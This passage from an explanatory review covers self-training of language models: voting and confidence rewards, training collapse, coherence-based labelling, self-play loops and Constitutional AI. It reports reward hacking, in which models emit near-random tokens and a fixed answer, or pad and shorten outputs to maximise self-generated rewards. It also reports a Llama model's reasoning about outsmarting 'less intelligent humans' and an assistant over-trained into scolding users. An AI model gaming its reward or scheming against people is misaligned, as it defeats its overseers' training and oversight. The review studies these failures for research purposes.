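With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60), or 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.35, the correct answer shrinks in proportion with the other minority answers, to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. A few rounds of training thus turn a near tie into near certainty about the wrong answer. On questions of opinion, the same arithmetic would push the probability of minority views toward zero.

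This calculation is idealised because a real training step moves only part of the way to the optimum. Even so, He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also amplify what the model already favours. Researchers call this effect sharpening.

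In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, for 100 passes each. The reward was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its tokens, instead of a vote. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and training only made it more probable. In two runs it changed from wrong to correct, and in one it changed from correct to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the answer with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, even though the model's most likely answer wasn't.

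### Training collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested voting on ordinary training sets instead of test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 MATH problems, and separately on 919 old AIME problems, and measured its accuracy on three other sets of contest problems. In both cases, training with voting roughly doubled the base model's accuracy and matched the best result of training with true answers.

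The third training set was DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, mostly from a website for competition mathematics. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of training with true answers, and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the voting reward, because attempts that end in the same answer always agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

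He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Training with voting at first matched or beat training with true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of answers per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

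They also compared five rewards on the same model and data, and found three patterns of failure. Voting and self-certainty declined gradually and held up best. Multiplying the token probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003. The two entropy-based rewards, which average over tokens, led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so padding an answer with it raises the reward.

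He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. Its timing depends heavily on the starting model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero reward accuracy by step 200. A related Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs still had more than 80% of its rewards right when the run ended. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using a short voting run to choose a base model, which takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say that the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are right, which seems hard to measure without them.

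### Small sets and wrong labels

Collapse depends on the number of problems as well as the length of training. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 but collapsed on sets of 512 or more, and the difference between 32 and 512 held for all three random seeds. Each step used 32 problems, so the smallest run used every problem 600 times, yet it drifted only about half as far from the original model as the 512-problem run. The researchers attribute this to the model memorising answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

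This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of voting. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that on a small set every attempt at a problem soon gives the same answer, so training stops changing the model. But they found that training had limited benefit over taking a vote among the untrained model's answers.

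Training on a small set can help even when the pseudo-labels are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was incorrect and held more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, not one vote matched the true answer, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had still risen. They also trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong. Those two were a favourable choice because they were the ones that had turned correct in the 25 single-problem runs. The model's confidence already favoured the right answers to them, and sharpening on any problem may have been enough to make it give those answers. Even random rewards improve some base models, so gains like these don't necessarily show that the model learned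 anything from the labels.

The single-problem derivation cannot explain such transfer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it is a mistake to analyze each problem separately. A training step sums the adjustments from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to parameters they all share. In the models they measured, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

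Whether wrong labels do harm depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction. Suppose each of 256 problems adjusts the model by one unit in a shared, useful direction and one unit in a random direction. The useful parts add up to 256, while the random parts mostly cancel and add up to about 16. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from voting were about as scattered as those from a random reward. On five models, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. Flipping up to 30% of the true rewards at random also left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones ruined it. These findings concern single updates, and over a full training run true answers still produced better majority votes.

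Training collapses on larger training sets, which seems odd if errors cancel better in large batches. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) offers an explanation based on parameters that push all answers the same way, such as toward a particular number. In Ding's mathematical model, there are N problems, each with two possible answers. The leaning between the two answers to problem i is u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all problems and λ sets how strongly v acts. Each u_i gets only 1/N of the training, while v gets a contribution from every problem. These contributions cancel as long as equal numbers of problems lean each way. A slight imbalance moves v, which tips more problems in the same direction and makes the imbalance worse.

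The process stops once the problems have settled on their own answers. With three votes per problem, this happens when the favoured answer reaches a probability of about 0.79. More problems take longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate critical number, above which all problems end up with the same answer:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ² · ln[ F\* / F(a) ] )

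Here δ is the initial imbalance and a is the initial confidence. F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the speed at which a problem sharpens on its own, where p is the probability of the favoured answer. F\* is the value of F at the point where problems settle. Raising the initial p from 0.62 to 0.73 makes the critical number about nine times larger, which fits the finding that some base models last much longer than others.

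In a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. However, the theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs no better than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding's account is compatible with Wilson's if the errors in each update leave a small shared remainder that later updates amplify, but neither paper shows this in a full-sized language model.

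### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. This kept nearly all the gains on other tests, but it requires some human labels. They also tried using fixed pseudo-labels, taken from a single round of voting by the original model, which made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy. When they trained only on the third of DAPO where the votes agreed most, the collapse came later, and accuracy over three passes matched that of training with true answers on the full set.

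Other methods try to make wrong answers less likely to win the vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) summarises two of them, *Co-rewarding* and *Self-Harmony*, which give the model the same question in different words. Self-Harmony picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60% of the votes on the original question but 10% on the reworded one scores 0.17, and loses to an answer with 35% and 40%, which scores 0.37. This should help with mistakes triggered by a particular wording, but not with a misconception that persists when the question is reworded. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also labels some answers as wrong, so that the model can learn from problems without a clear winner. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to check the candidates,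 which can overturn a popular wrong answer but makes the method depend on an outside verifier again.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a method that gives graded rewards and masks the outcome during optimisation, so that training does not directly push up one particular answer. The paper reports that the number of different answers fell steadily under ordinary voting, but under its method stayed close to the level seen when training with true answers.

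Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model without a vote in *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation*. The model writes four solutions to a problem. A frozen copy of the original model then reads two of them, one at a time, and predicts each next token of the other two. Chen's team measures how much each solution it read shifts those predictions, relative to its predictions after reading a solution to an unrelated problem. If both solutions shift a token's probability in the same direction, the smaller shift becomes part of the training target; otherwise neither shift is used. A solution with a wrong final answer can therefore still contribute a useful step.

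This method raised Qwen3-8B's average score over three years of AIME from 21.4% to 54.4%. In the same comparison, voting reached only 22.4% and training with true answers only 23.1%. The weak result with true answers suggests that the set-up didn't suit the reinforcement learning methods. Chen and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode for long reasoning, so their method may have partly recovered a skill that the model already had. The reported model had trained for only 50 steps, far too few to show whether it would avoid the collapse that He and colleagues saw at 1,000 steps.

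### Eliciting labels by consistency

Agreement can also produce labels for judgements that have no final number, such as which of two replies is more helpful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α · Σ_i log P( y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples ) − I(D)

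The sum is high when the pretrained model can predict each label y_i from the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Checking for contradictions alone would not be enough. For example, it would be consistent to label as true the claims that lying is more harmless than honesty and that cheating on code's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and to label the reverse claims false. But those labels fit badly with the idea of harm that the model has learned from human text.

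Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

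Wen's team used the resulting labels to fine-tune Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and measured their accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

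For Alpaca, each reference label was one human annotator's judgement, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM was therefore better than a single annotator at predicting the majority view. On the blog posts, human judges scored only 60%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled in this way, and used it to turn the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet into an assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which presumably learned from human preferences. People also wrote the standard used for the labels, "more helpful, harmless, and honest". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the full pipeline semi-supervised because the search uses no labels but relies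 on a pretrained model.

ICM can only find concepts that the model already has and that stand out in the data. When Wen's team defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Datasets in which something other than the truth stands out are more worrying. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets of this kind, and they misled every method it studied. The paper warns that earlier tests may have overstated how well such methods work, and that without true labels a failure in real use could go unnoticed.

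A small amount of human input can make these methods much more accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions, then obtained true answers to the four questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups with the worst predictions, including a gain of 33% for Nigeria, but did not change significantly for the other groups. For those three groups, the labels became less coherent as they became more accurate, so the most coherent labels had not been the most accurate.

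## Models that write their own problems

The methods described so far still take most of their questions from people. In self-play, the model writes the problems it learns from. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became stronger at Go than any human player, starting from only the rules. It played against itself, using a search procedure to look ahead before each move. A neural network guided the search by suggesting moves and estimating who was winning. The network was then trained to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search rated best, which made later searches stronger.

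Self-play works in Go because the rules determine which moves are legal, and every game ends with a winner. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can check a line of play by replaying it. Go also supplies new problems automatically, since a stronger opponent creates harder positions. Language has no comparable rules for deciding, for example, which steps are allowed in explaining why a war began or which of two explanations is better. A language model that writes its own problems therefore needs another source of correct answers.

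### The Absolute Zero loop

Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero around the programming language Python, whose rules are as exact as those of Go. One model acts as both proposer and solver. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. In the simplest version, the loop has six steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input for it.
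2. Python runs the program. The software discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the task joins a growing store.
3. The software hides either the output or the input.
4. The model tries several times to work out the hidden part.
5. Python checks each attempt.
6. Training updates the model on its work in both roles.

Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and adds the two largest numbers that remain. The input [3, 1, 3, 5] gives 8. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 8. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 8. Any such input counts as correct, including [7, 1].

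In an induction task, the proposer takes a program from the store and writes several new inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs, but not the program. It has to write a program that also works on the other half, so one that only lists the examples it has seen would fail.

The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s:

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

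If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. It receives no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right, because the solver would learn little from it. Zhao and colleagues say they want to encourage moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve. One success in 8 attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while four successes give only 0.5.

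The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. A badly formatted response in either role receives −1. The software then turns rewards into advantages much as GRPO does, but it compares each response with others in the same role and type of task, instead of with other answers to the same question. With two roles and three types of task, it computes six separate averages.

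### Results

In its main result, Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and maths tests. The best comparison model trained on curated data, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 maths problems. The Absolute Zero model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all of its training tasks were about code. Models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

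The comparison with Open-Reasoner-Zero isn't quite fair, because that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coder version. Starting from the ordinary version, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. But the best model that started from the coder version and trained on curated data scored only 44.3. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 46.7. Self-written tasks therefore seem to be about as good as tens of thousands of curated ones for training models of this kind.

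The gains depended heavily on the base model. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on curated maths problems raised its score by 4.5. A weak base model presumably gains less because it writes less useful tasks and solves fewer of them.

Learning to write better problems added only 1.4 points to the ordinary 7B model's score. Zhao's team raised the score from 39.8 to 45.4 by training only the solver, and to 46.8 by training both roles. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on tasks that Python had checked. The variety of tasks mattered more than training the proposer. The score reached only 43.3 when the model trained on deduction tasks alone, and 43.8 when the proposer wrote new tasks without seeing earlier ones.

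### What people supplied to Absolute Zero

"Zero data" here means nobody supplied training problems or answers after pretraining. The base model had already learned from human-written text and code. Zhao's team chose the three types of task, wrote the prompts for each role, designed the rewards and provided one starting example, a function that returns its input unchanged. They say the loop can start without this example. They also wrote the safety filter, a list of banned packages that could damage the system running the generated programs.

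The filter covers what the programs do, but not what the model writes while reasoning. In the Llama run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several worrying passages and conclude that such systems still need oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks. The quoted passage alone doesn't show that self-play caused the problem, since a model trained on web text can produce sinister sentences for many reasons. But the rewards depended only on answers, task difficulty and format, so they didn't discourage such passages.

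### Problems labelled by vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without the Python interpreter. They start with two copies of a base model and train one to write maths problems and the other to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, as in TTRL. If a share p of the answers agree with that label, the proposer earns

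1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing a problem that resembles others in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full point before the penalty, while nine earn only 0.2. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 problems. The software keeps those with three to seven matching answers, and the solver trains on them with GRPO.

A vote is usually most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but R-Zero rewards problems on which they differ. An ambiguous problem can also split the vote and earn as much reward as a hard one. Absolute Zero avoids this weakness because it gets its answers by running Python, whose output is correct however hard the task is for the solver.

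The pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on. Huang's team sampled 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that measure, 79% of the pseudo-labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score still rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over those rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after one round. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

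R-Zero can still be useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. A 4-billion-parameter model that went through R-Zero first scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.69 points higher. The voting method only works for problems with definite answers, but *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

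### Repetitive problems

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4B model's average score rose to 49.1, then fell to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started. The 8B model's average fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1. They attribute the declines to repetition in the generated problems. When GPT-4o compared new problems with the most similar earlier ones, it classified 71% as duplicates at first and 84% by the end.

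R-Zero's penalty missed this because it compares only the wording of problems, and only within one batch. The proposer can repeat an old problem in the next round, or change its story but keep the mathematics, without being penalized. For example, one problem might ask how many of ten chickens and rabbits are rabbits if they have 28 legs in total, and another might ask how many of ten cars and motorbikes are cars if they have 28 wheels in total. Both problems lead to the same two equations and the answer 4.

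R-Diverse stores earlier problems and checks whether new ones need similar methods to solve. A code-writing model translates each problem into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The proposer loses reward if a new problem is too close to any single earlier one, or too close to the earlier ones on average. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget them.

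With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4B model's average was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 52.6. The average reached only 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of methods. Because R-Diverse still labels problems by vote, the improvement suggests that wrong labels were not the only reason for R-Zero's decline.

It doesn't show that the decline has gone away. More than half of the new problems still duplicated old ones. The five rounds also included only 75 updates of the solver, and training by vote can take hundreds of updates to collapse.

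### Questions drawn from documents

Giving the proposer documents to read is another way to get new problems and better answers. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, with a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

This is meant to solve two problems with closed self-play. A model that trains on its own unchecked facts can compound its errors, and a proposer with only the same information as the solver has difficulty generating challenging questions. In SPICE, the questions became harder over time. For a passage about the solar system, an early question was about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. A later question described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the solver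 had to use proportions to work out how far away the star was.

SPICE also uses a different reward for the proposer. If the solver's success rate is s, the variance of its scores is v = s(1 − s), and a valid question earns

exp( −(v − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

The reward is highest when the solver is right half the time. Scores within a group then differ most, and the solver learns from those differences. Liu, Jin and colleagues tried four reward rules in their own system, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The threshold rule gives a reward of 1 for any question the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. R-Zero's rule counts an answer as a "success" if it matches the most common answer.

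| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's rule | Threshold rule | R-Zero's rule | SPICE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Average test score after training** | 40.7 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 44.9 |

The two rules that favour a success rate of one half beat both the threshold rule and the rule that favours the hardest solvable tasks. This fits the concern about Absolute Zero's formula, but a single comparison on one small model is not enough to confirm it.

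The documents also helped SPICE, which scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them in another comparison. However, the documents are a human input, although nobody labelled them. The software accepts any question in the correct format, so a proposer that misreads a passage can produce a wrong answer key.

*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed collection with the open web. Given the name of a subject, such as medicine, the model divides it into narrower topics. The software retrieves web pages on a topic, removes advertisements and menus, and then runs much the same game as SPICE. It returns more often to topics that have recently produced questions of useful difficulty. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 14.79 points in medicine this way.

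Both papers tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the same eleven benchmarks, so their average scores show how much such results vary from one laboratory to another:

| Training method | Score in SPICE's tests | Score in WIST's tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | not tested |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 41.8 |
| WIST | not tested | 43.1 |

SPICE led R-Zero by 5.4 points in its own developers' tests but by only 1.2 in WIST's. Part of the difference may come from the documents, since WIST's tests used only SPICE's mathematical collection. In the SPICE developers' tests, using that collection alone lowered SPICE's average score by 1.7 points. Documents helped in both sets of tests, but how much they helped is unclear.

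### Search engines

In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) let both proposer and solver use a search engine. They want the proposer to write questions that take several searches, called hops. For instance, finding where a film's director was born requires first finding out who directed it. If k of the solver's n answers are right, the proposer's difficulty reward is (n − k)/(n − 1), or 0 if k is 0 or n. The proposer also gets a small reward for format. With five attempts, the difficulty reward is 1 for one right answer and 0.25 for four.

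Measuring difficulty takes a lot of compute because each attempt involves several searches. In standard GRPO, the proposer would write four questions from each starting prompt and the solver would try each one four times, for 20 responses per prompt. Yue's team has the proposer write one question per prompt and compares its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops. The solver tries each question five times, so each prompt takes only six responses.

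Dr. Zero's average accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model was 0.326, almost the same as the 0.327 of Search-R1, which learned from human-written questions and answers. With 7 billion parameters, Dr. Zero scored 0.372 and Search-R1 scored 0.384. The 3-billion-parameter Dr. Zero scored higher than Search-R1 on all three tests of single-hop questions but lower on all four tests of multi-hop questions, the kind its proposer was supposed to improve. On Bamboogle, one of the multi-hop tests, it scored 0.200 against Search-R1's 0.315.

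### Games and environments

Some researchers have returned to games, where the rules determine who wins. SPIRAL trains a language model by having it play text-based zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the comparison by Li, He and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score from 42.6 to 47.0, slightly above Absolute Zero's 46.4 but below R-Zero's 49.1. However, Liu, Jin and colleagues note that someone has to design the games carefully.

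Molfetta and colleagues use games less directly. They first train separate game-playing networks through self-play on board games, much as DeepMind did. At each position, the search records its chosen move, the alternatives and what would follow from them. Software checks these records by replaying them, then turns them into written reasoning for training the language model. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six maths benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The maths gains varied in size between base models. The language model's own mistakes don't limit the quality of this data, because another system plays the games.

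In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the games itself. Each game is a Python program with two functions. One sets up the starting situation, and the other takes an action and returns the new situation, a score and whether the game has ended. A word-guessing game, for example, can pick a secret word, show which letters are right after each guess and stop after six turns. Unlike the problems in Absolute Zero or R-Zero, such a game can take many steps and contains its own checking program.

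The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. The solver plays with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two results. If the hint raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible or trivial, because the solver then always fails or always succeeds, with or without the hint. But this scheme would also reward a game of guessing a long random number that the hint reveals. Liu, Yu and colleagues include checks on the environments and measures against reward hacking in their training recipe.

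With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best training on a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks. On two tests of software tool use, it gained 5.7 and 13.9 points. The model is larger than those in most self-play studies, which makes the result more relevant to practical systems. However, SPADE still depends on outside text, because its proposer reads documents from a pretraining corpus. The proposer also keeps a memory of earlier environments, and the developers found both the documents and the memory critical to SPADE's success.

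### Why closed loops run out

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) explains that a model can learn from problems it wrote itself because posing a problem can be easier than solving it. For example, differentiation is easier than integration, so a proposer can differentiate a function by fixed rules and ask the solver to recover the original. The solver's answer can then be checked by differentiating it. If the integral is too hard, the solver never succeeds and learns nothing.

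They argue that self-play stalls when the new problems no longer contain patterns that the model can learn. To measure this, they borrow a quantity called epiplexity. It comes from looking for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the description of the model itself, which captures the patterns it has learned. The second is the average cost of whatever remains unpredictable. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model within given limits on size and computation. In practice, Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate it by training a model and adding up, over all the tokens, how much less surprising each became:

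Σ_i [ log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) ]

Here P_i is the model just before it trains on token Z_i, and P_M is the fully trained model. If a token's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, its surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, so it contributes 2 bits to the score. A fair coin toss contributes nothing because its result stays unpredictable. A sentence the model has already memorized contributes almost nothing because it was predictable from the start.

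Liu, Qi and colleagues ran self-play on Absolute Zero's three types of task and measured how much learnable information the data contained during training. The amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into a few patterns. Induction tasks contained much more learnable information than the other two types. This fits Zhao's finding that removing induction lowered scores, and it suggests that choosing the right kind of problem can matter as much as making problems harder.

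The paper proposes that developers keep improving the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, give the model more parameters or longer reasoning as the data becomes richer, and let the system look for outside information that matches its current weaknesses. WIST's choice of topics is a step towards the third remedy. But the paper's experiments only diagnose the problem and do not test the full set of remedies. The paper also acknowledges that epiplexity is a recent measure with little validation, and that data can be full of learnable patterns that do not help with the task.

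Outside documents may not always be necessary, at least for a short training run. *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) trains models to answer questions about long collections of documents that the models wrote. The model writes a question, its answer and the supporting facts in a short outline, then expands the outline into eight documents about a fictional world. Fixing the answer first avoids relying on the model to find it in a text too long for it to handle reliably. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4, compared with 56.6 for the better of two datasets built from outside text.

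That result came from a single batch of problems and 72 training steps, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could keep improving. Most of the problems were also useless for training. The model always answered 69% of its filtered reasoning questions correctly and always got 13% wrong, leaving only 18% with mixed results. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the useful share was 13%. Wan and Chen inspected the questions that the models always got wrong and found that many were defective, for example because two of the documents contradicted each other.

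## AI judges in place of human raters

A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful or career advice is sound. OpenAI relied on its contractors' rankings for requests like these. Many developers now train on AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than a person, judges the answers. The model needs a standard to judge by, which people usually write.

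### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without asking anyone to label replies as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests.

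This assistant first corrected its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The software then prompts it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the assistant writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking. The software repeated this four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing a principle at random each time. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the requests while trying to provoke earlier models, and a model wrote the rest.

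Bai's team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

Next came the AI preferences. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each request, and a feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a randomly chosen principle. The software recorded the probability of each option, not just the winner. If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.20, rescaling turns these into a label of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The reward model's loss on this pair is then

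−0.75 · log σ(d) − 0.25 · log σ(−d)

where d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, which means d is about 1.10. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss would keep falling as d grew, so even a close call would push the two scores far apart. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always ended up close to certain, so they limited its labels to between 0.40 and 0.60.

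The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so Constitutional AI replaced human judgements about harm but not about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as in RLHF.

Too much of this training made the assistant scold users or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers. The team reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which was much quicker than collecting new labels from people.

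### How Anthropic's constitution has changed

Anthropic has used this approach to train Claude since 2023. Its old constitution was basically a list of principles, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 the company replaced the list, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026), with a long document that explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It wrote the document mainly for Claude.

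Anthropic also uses the constitution in more ways during training than it did in 2022. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data for future models, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, and responses that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible responses, much as the feedback model did in 2022. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Lawfare that the company wants to avoid training the model to have anything that conflicts with the constitution.

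Anthropic applies the document to its mainline, general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company still pays people to compare replies.

### One model as writer and judge

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the assistant improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write answers and judge them, hoping it would get better at both.

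Training began with human-annotated data. The 70-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 first learned from 3,200 requests and highly ranked replies that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant. It also learned from 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. An earlier version of the model wrote these gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

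The model then went through two rounds of training on its own judgements:

1. Another model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new requests that resemble the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
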